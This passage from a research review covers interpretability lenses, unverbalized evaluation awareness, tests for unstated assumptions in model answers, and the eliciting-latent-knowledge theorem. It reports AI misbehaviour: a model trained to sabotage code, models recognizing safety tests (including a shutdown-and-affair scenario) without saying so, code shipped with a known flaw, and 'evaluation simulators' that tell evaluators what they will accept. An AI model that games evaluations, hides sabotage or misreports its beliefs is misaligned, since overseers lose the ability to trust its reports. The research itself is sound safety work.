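Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one. Averaging over positions and 1,000 texts removes effects specific to one context and keeps the activation's general tendency to make the model say certain words. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's last step gives a ranked list of those words. The logit lens is the special case that leaves out $J_\ell$.

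The researchers mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the model was using the unspoken word.

These sayable patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. To test whether they affect what a model reports, the researchers asked it to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's representation into the part that the lens captures, typically 6% to 7% of its variation, and the rest. When they swapped only the captured part for another item's, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

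A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, Claude has to track how many characters are in each line. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude usually answered correctly.

An assumption about a patient's age could work the same way. "Adult" might be missing from the lens while the model writes the dose and show up only when somebody asks about age. The model's reply could still accurately report what it had relied on. In the game of twenty questions, by contrast, the models seemed to make their choice only when asked.

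Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to safety tests. In one, Claude is an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut Claude down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. This recognition was mostly not hidden, since in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary of the same research, gives a better example of hidden content, from a model trained to sabotage code. On ordinary coding requests, the model's output looked unremarkable, but the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". It showed nothing similar for an unmodified model.

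These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often the lens misses a suspicion or returns "fake" when the model has none. Measuring that requires many prompts and a label for each one.

### Recognizing a test without saying so

Evaluators need such a measurement because models increasingly recognize tests without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When evaluators asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

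Whether a model recognizes an evaluation can vary from prompt to prompt, unlike a planted word or gender, so each answer needs its own label. Donnelly and colleagues created these labels by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation. They trained it first on invented documents about a family of models that do this, then on edited examples of its own reasoning, with the remarks about evaluation and the sign removed.

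The sign depends on what the model is told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default, 94.3% when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, and none when the prompt stated the opposite. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it appeared in 99.7% of answers without either statement. The sign therefore mainly shows whether the model recognized an exam-style question, and it misses much of what people usually mean by awareness of a safety test.

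The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations, using detectors that had no information about what the sign meant. They used ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring evaluation-related words in the Jacobian lens, and an oracle that they asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method just before the model began to reason. The last column is the median of the other four.

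| | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |
| Oracle with its training switched off | 0.431 | 0.196 | 0.294 | 0.512 | 0.362 |

No method did well on all four sets, and on Triggers none was clearly better than chance. Even these figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best version of each method using the same results. The scores on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, are weak evidence because its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

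The last row makes the oracle's training look more useful than it was. An AUROC of 0.196 is far from chance, and reversing the answers would give 0.804. When the researchers tested the untrained copy with its own best question format and layer, its median was 0.580, so training added only about 0.05.

On WildChat and Triggers, the probes fell to near chance later in the reasoning, even though the model may recognize a test only while reasoning, after the activations in the table were recorded. The probes may also have measured something slightly different from what the sign records. Either way, an evaluator could not rely on them to decide whether a model had recognized a particular prompt as a test.

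### Does success on planted knowledge carry over?

There is some reason to think that it does. Oracles trained only on original models could read facts from copies that had learned something new, and the Jacobian lens finds unstated reasoning steps in a commercial model that nobody had altered for the purpose. A belief that affects a model's output must also affect its activations somewhere, however the model acquired it.

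But planted knowledge can be artificially easy to read. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated chat. This left such strong traces of the secret word that methods of reading activations looked "unrealistically effective". The final versions used ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data. That may partly explain why Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named only 21% of secret words, while Bersia and Gaintseva's named 94% in models trained only on the word game. The two studies also used different models and prompts. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets from ordinary training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to find.

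The controls also require the knowledge to have been planted. A researcher can compare a model trained to hide "gold" with the original, but there is no earlier version of a model that lacks only its assumptions about patients' ages. The oracle can get the planted word only from the subject's activations, but it probably shares the assumptions its original model learned. If it answers "an adult", the auditor can't tell whether that came from the subject's activations or from the oracle's own assumptions.

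In another respect, ordinary assumptions could be easier to uncover. The models with planted secrets were trained to deny what they knew, and the most successful text methods worked by getting around that training. A model that assumes a patient is an adult has not been trained to deny it, so a plain question may be enough to reveal the assumption, if someone thinks to ask it. The auditors in the secret-knowledge study did not have to work out what to ask about, because the researchers told them what type of secret to look for.

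A more realistic test would plant an assumption without training the model to hide it. Cywiński and colleagues note that their method for gender would work for almost any attribute of a user, including age. Researchers could train one copy of a model on medical advice that always suits adults and another on advice that always suits children, with plenty of ordinary chat mixed into both. The auditors would know only that the copies may assume something about patients. If they named age for both copies, that would be better evidence that these methods can find assumptions nobody has pointed out to the auditors. If they found only the assumption about children, it would probably be because they and their tools also default to adults.

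## How far can tests of stated answers reveal what a model takes for granted?

A calibration test can detect a false assumption only if it includes cases where the assumption fails and the answer key is right about those cases. Suppose a model always recommends the adult dose of a painkiller and states 95% confidence. That dose is right for 95% of adults and 5% of children. If every test patient is an adult, confidence and accuracy agree. If 20% are children, accuracy is

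$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

and the model is overconfident by 18 points. Its developers could remove that gap by lowering every confidence to 77%.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for everyone | 0.18 | 0.210 |
| 77% for everyone | 0 | 0.177 |
| 95% for adults, 5% for children | 0 | 0.048 |

Lowering the model's stated confidence to 77% restores calibration, but every child still gets an adult dose. That figure is also accurate only while a fifth of the patients are children. In a children's hospital, the model would still state 77% confidence but be right 5% of the time.

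More generally, let a be the share of test cases in which the assumption holds. Let $r_1$ be the model's accuracy in those cases and $r_0$ its accuracy in the others. The answer key may make the same assumption in a share k of the other cases, where the evaluator then marks the model right at the rate $r_1$. If the model's confidence equals $r_1$, its measured overconfidence is

$$(1-a)(1-k)(r_1-r_0)$$

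With a correct key, this gives 0.2 × 1 × 0.9, or 18 points. If the key lists the adult dose for half of the children, the gap falls to 9 points, and if it lists the adult dose for all of them, the gap is zero. The gap is also zero when a = 1, however badly the model does on children. With a key that lists the adult dose for every child, a better model that gave 95% of children the right dose would score below 80%, while the model that ignores age would score 95%.

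When a gap appears, its size doesn't identify the cause. An assumption that fails in 60% of cases and lowers accuracy by 30 points would also produce an 18-point gap, as would general overconfidence. Reading the wrong answers is more informative. In 100 test cases, the model would make about 23 errors, 19 of them on children, and an evaluator who read them all would probably notice that most involved children.

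### Five ways to extend the test

The painkiller question is underspecified, which means it is clear but leaves out something needed to answer it. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) lists a missing component as one type of underspecification, and here that component is the patient. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an ambiguous request usually contains its competing readings, whereas nothing in an underspecified request shows what is missing. A model can fill in a likely value and answer confidently.

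An evaluator could look for the assumption in several ways:

| Method | Example | What the evaluator must think of first |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the assumption | "Did you assume that the patient was an adult?" | Age |
| Ask for a list of assumptions | "What did your answer take for granted?" | No particular assumption |
| Ask for confidence if the assumption fails | "How sure are you if the patient is a child?" | Age, and the alternative to an adult |
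| Vary the input | Add "for a six-year-old" | Age, and which ages to try |
| Allow a clarifying question | "You may ask one question before you answer." | That something may be missing, but not what |

An evaluator who has not thought of age can use only the list or the clarifying question. If age doesn't come up, the evaluator won't know that anything is missing.

### Asking about the assumption directly

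Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, studied a presupposition in computer code. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk from past records. One task was to predict how likely a child is to be reported again if child-welfare workers do not investigate the current report. The records include families that workers investigated and helped, which probably lowered the risk. Training a program on all the records presupposes that the outcomes would have been the same without help, so the program will underestimate the risk for children who benefit from help. One remedy is to train only on cases that workers did not investigate.

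After the six older models wrote their programs, Zhang and Coston asked them which children's outcomes they had used and how confident they were that this choice avoided the distortion. The models could also reply that their approach did not try to avoid it. They gave this reply for 306 of the 410 flawed programs (75%), but also for 104 of the 830 sound ones (13%).

The answers depended on the format. When the researchers asked for a category such as "somewhat confident" instead of a percentage, 331 of 1,260 responses changed from that admission to a level of confidence, while only four changed the other way. Some of the 331 may have changed to "not at all confident", which is nearly the same admission. The wording of the two questions also differed slightly, so the format may not be the only cause.

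A direct question can therefore uncover a good deal, but this one already included the finding by mentioning that some children had received services and that this could distort the results. The model may have worked out its answer only when asked, as with the secret choices in twenty questions.

### Asking for a list of assumptions

Models sometimes disclose a presupposition without being asked. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, often explained the problem with the child-welfare records and then left it in the program. They did this in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. In 109 of these 167 responses, the model explicitly warned that its program did not estimate what would happen without intervention. Someone who ran the program without reading the explanation would not have learned of the presupposition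 built into it.

Models less often stated the assumptions behind a sound program. Learning only from the cases that workers did not investigate assumes, for example, that the records contain everything that affected both the decision to investigate and the child's risk. When the prompt told models to use this method, the older ones named at least one such assumption in 2.4% of sound responses and the newer ones in 21.1%. The rate varied widely among the newer models. Opus 5.5 named one in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses, while the other four together did so in 25 of 120.

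Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, tested what happens when a researcher asks for the list. On Wu's definition, an implicit assumption of a program meets three conditions:

- The request does not state it.
- The program behaves as if it were true.
- A different choice would also satisfy the request but would make the program behave differently.

The adult patient example meets the same conditions, with "answer" in place of "program". In one of Wu's examples, the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's program returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves and assumed that only one pair would fit.

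Wu gave models a request and the finished program, then asked for every decision that the request had not required, with a realistic alternative to each. The score, $F_1$, combines precision P (the share of listed assumptions that were on a reference list) and recall R (the share of the reference list that the model found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On 180 tasks, the best combination of open models scored 0.82 when an assumption of the same kind counted as a match, but only 0.66 when a match required the same decision. In a preliminary test on 30 tasks, the structured prompt scored 0.59, a plain request for a list scored 0.41, and asking what the model would want to clarify before coding scored 0.37. The clarifying questions were at a disadvantage because the reference list contained decisions already made in the code, and a good question may concern something else.

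A different model from the one that wrote the program can make the list. Either way, the model works from the text, as a human reviewer would, so the list isn't evidence of self-knowledge. This hardly affects the list's usefulness for finding unexamined assumptions.

The choice of prompt can also exclude some assumptions. *HiddenLens* (2026) describes a tool that first picks out the ambiguous terms in a software requirement, then asks a model for the hidden assumption behind each one, the risk if that assumption is wrong, and a question that would settle it. The painkiller question has no ambiguous word that stands for the patient's age, so a tool built this way could easily miss an assumption about age.

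### Confidence if an assumption fails

A list of assumptions doesn't show which ones matter. An evaluator could ask the model how likely each assumption is to hold, and how confident it would be in its answer if that assumption were false.

The evaluator can use the law of total probability to combine these figures into an overall confidence, then compare it with the one the model stated. In the earlier version of this check, the evaluator had to think of the patient's age, but here it could come from the list.

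Several mild assumptions can together make an answer much less likely to be right. Wu's tasks contained an average of 3.8 assumptions. Suppose an answer rests on four independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, and is right 95% of the time when all four hold but never otherwise. Its chance of being right is 0.9⁴ × 0.95, or 62%. A model could therefore be far too confident in an answer even if it rated each assumption as reasonable.

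This method also depends on how well the model estimates those probabilities. A model trained mostly on adult cases may underestimate the probability that a case involves a child. Its probabilities would then be wrong even if they were perfectly consistent with each other.

### What happens when the missing information appears

Researchers can test what a model takes for granted by changing its input, without relying on what it reports about itself. In Zhang and Coston's study, the newer models could do the right analysis but mostly didn't without a hint. When the prompt gave no hint, they avoided the flaw in only 23% of child-welfare programs and 2% of healthcare programs. When the prompt explained in plain language how interventions affect outcomes and when people would use the predictions, they avoided the flaw in 448 of 450 programs across all three subjects.

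Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, did something similar with 653 questions that people had posted with pictures in Korean online communities. For each question, they wrote a second version that stated the missing context. With the context stated, GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48.5% to 56.7% and GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. With web search, GPT-5 scored about 55.6% on the original questions, still below the 57.6% it scored on the explicit versions without search.

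Besides clarifying the user's intentions, the rewritten questions described what was in the picture and named things, such as a video game, that a model might have failed to recognize. Some of the improvement came from this extra information, so the gains probably overstate how much unstated assumptions hurt a model's performance.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed information from questions for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To find out what people leave out, they compared the first and final versions of questions that three junior researchers had put to such an agent. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final version added something missing from the first. The first version lacked scope, such as a time or population, in 45% of these pairs, precise terms in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%. They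 then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks, for example by replacing "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers".

The reports became significantly worse at meeting the original need, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so an evaluator who checked only the citations would have missed the decline. The agents also drew their search terms less from the user's question and more from words that appeared in neither the question nor the documents they had found, which suggests that they filled the gaps from their training.

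A lower score after information is removed doesn't always reflect a flaw in the model, since a human researcher couldn't guess the missing population either. But a human could ask about it or state what they had assumed. *LHAW* (2026) tests whether an omission matters by running agents on the shortened task and checking whether they fail consistently, reach different results or do just as well. The evaluator must still choose which information to remove.

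### Do models ask?

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models answered more than 95% of the time, and even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on no more than about 5% of ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant documents made clarifying questions even rarer.

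The word "knowing" in the paper's title slightly overstates what the models can do. Most of them were worse at recognizing unambiguous questions and tended to call too many questions ambiguous, which inflates their success on the ambiguous ones. Still, the models asked for clarification so rarely that a model's failure to ask about age would be almost no evidence of whether it could tell that age was missing.

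Sometimes a model can find a missing fact without asking, for example by opening a patient's record. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 scenarios in which an agent could discover unstated requirements, such as privacy limits, by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

Asking more questions helps less when a model's assumptions are usually right. If a model assumes that patients are adults and 20% are children, asking everyone's age could raise its accuracy from 77% to 95%. If only 1% are children, its accuracy is already 94.1%, and asking 100 people would prevent about one error. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they made models check for false presuppositions, because the checks also disrupted answers to ordinary questions.

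### When model, evaluator and answer key agree

Zhang and Coston describe a real case in which the answer key contained the false assumption. A widely used healthcare algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their health needs. It looked well calibrated against cost records for both Black and White patients. But at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker, because spending reflected need differently in the two groups. Exposing this required comparing the scores with how ill the patients were. Testing more patients or getting a better calibration score would not have revealed it.

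Evaluators can also pick up a presupposition from the model. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study in which researchers gave analysts' AI agents arbitrary preferences about choices such as which outcome to measure and which groups to compare. The expert analysts followed those preferences in 86% of choices. If an analyst lets a model choose the outcome measure and then tests the model's predictions against that measure, the test will rest on the same assumptions as the model's choice.

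A second model might notice what the first one missed, but only if it has different blind spots. Suppose each of two models misses a share m of the assumptions, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Together they miss

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two models each miss 25% of the assumptions and their misses are independent, together they overlook about 6%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, together they overlook about 21%, so the second model catches few of the assumptions the first one missed.

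In Wu's results, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found assumptions of the right kind for 75% of the reference list, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite did so for 73%. If their misses were independent, a combined list would cover about 93%. The actual combined list covered only 82%, perhaps partly because it discarded entries with low confidence. Under the stricter rule that the decision itself must match, combining the lists raised $F_1$ only from 0.654 to 0.662.

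The reference list has the same weakness. GPT-4o wrote it using the same structured prompt, then scored 0.81 on the stricter measure, well above any other model. That score may reflect greater skill at the task or only the similarity between its answers and the list it wrote. Two developers checked 111 of the entries and, after settling their disagreements, removed two and added none. No model would therefore lose points for missing an assumption that GPT-4o had left off the list.

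A second model is much better at judging responses when someone tells it what to look for. Zhang and Coston used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the programs, with a rubric that described the flaw and the acceptable remedies. In the main sample of responses from newer models, it agreed with one of the authors on 104 of 105 programs. It was less reliable at checking whether the explanations described the programs accurately. It accepted all 105, but the author found three that were wrong.

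Familiarity with a problem seems to help too. Without a hint, the newer models avoided the flaw in 78% of employment programs, compared with 2% of healthcare programs. Zhang and Coston suspect this is because researchers have often used the employment data to study this problem. If they are right, two models that learned from similar text will tend to catch the presuppositions that people have already written about and miss the others. A paediatrician, or hospital records of children who received the wrong dose, would be a more independent check on the painkiller answer than another language model.

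### Training a model to report what it believes

Asking a model about its assumptions works only if it reports them honestly, so developers might try to train it to be honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study whether such training can guarantee honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. "Latent" means hidden from the people asking the questions. A solution would be a training method that produces a capable model which honestly reports its beliefs, even about hidden facts.

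In Friedl and colleagues' main example, a model reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers see the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about those measurements. They also want to know whether the sun was shining, which the reports do not include. The model may be able to infer this from the measurements, but the developers cannot check its answer directly.

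An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the model's best guess. Formally, when a model observes o, the answer y is honest if

$$P(Y=y \mid o) \ge P(Y=\hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat y$$

where the probabilities are the model's own. If the model thinks sunshine 60% likely and cloud 40% likely, "sunny" is the honest answer even on a day that was cloudy. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information to settle the question. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem a good way to train honesty.

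The trouble is that a model can earn the same rewards by predicting which answer the evaluator will accept. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator. Suppose developers train a model to say whether a patient is an adult or a child, and the evaluator is unfamiliar with English schools, where children in Year 2 are six or seven:

| The user writes | Evaluator's view | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
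|---|---|---|---|
| "My husband is 45." | Adult | Adult | Adult |
| "My daughter is six." | Child | Child | Child |
| "He goes back to Year 2 on Monday." | Adult, in the second year of university | Child | Adult |

If training contains only messages like the first two, the evaluator's feedback is perfect and both models earn full reward. They differ only on the third message. A training method that could produce any model with the highest possible training reward could therefore produce the simulator. This central theorem applies whenever the evaluator would make a mistake somewhere outside the training data, even if its feedback during training was perfect.

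The evaluator may make predictable mistakes during training. If the third message is in the training data, for example, "adult" earns the reward and "child" does not. Friedl and colleagues prove that every model that does as well as possible in such training will be an evaluation simulator.

If a test's answer key is entirely correct, an honest model and one that simulates the evaluator get the same score, but the simulator scores higher if the key contains the evaluator's mistakes. A strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, does not solve this, because someone has to know the outcome to calculate it.

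### What the theorem leaves open

The central theorem shows that a certain kind of training may produce a simulator, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. Training would usually produce the honest model if that were easier to learn, but the simulator might be easier.

Much also depends on the assumption that the training method could produce any of the models that do equally well in training. If one of those models is dishonest elsewhere, the conclusion follows almost at once. Real training methods are more likely to produce some equally successful models than others, though nobody can yet rely on this tendency to favour honesty. The proof also considers models that behave optimally in every training situation, which real models do not.

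Developers could also try to break the tie with information other than the model's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest future research on feedback based on a model's internal workings. If a probe could separate the patient's likely age from the evaluator's opinion of it, training could reward answers that matched the likely age. The probe would have to keep working on messages that the evaluator misunderstands, and nobody has reliable labels for checking it on those messages.

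Developers can sometimes make a hidden fact observable, just as Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846 after astronomers had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. For example, a patient's date of birth would settle the question about Year 2. Adding such cases to the training data would catch a simulator that repeats this mistake, but the theorem still applies if the evaluator would make other mistakes.

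Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. This leaves out much of the difficulty of finding unexamined presuppositions, because the developers must already have thought of age before they can ask about it. The model also might not represent age separately. If it has only a tendency to give the usual dose, it may have no belief about the patient's age to report.
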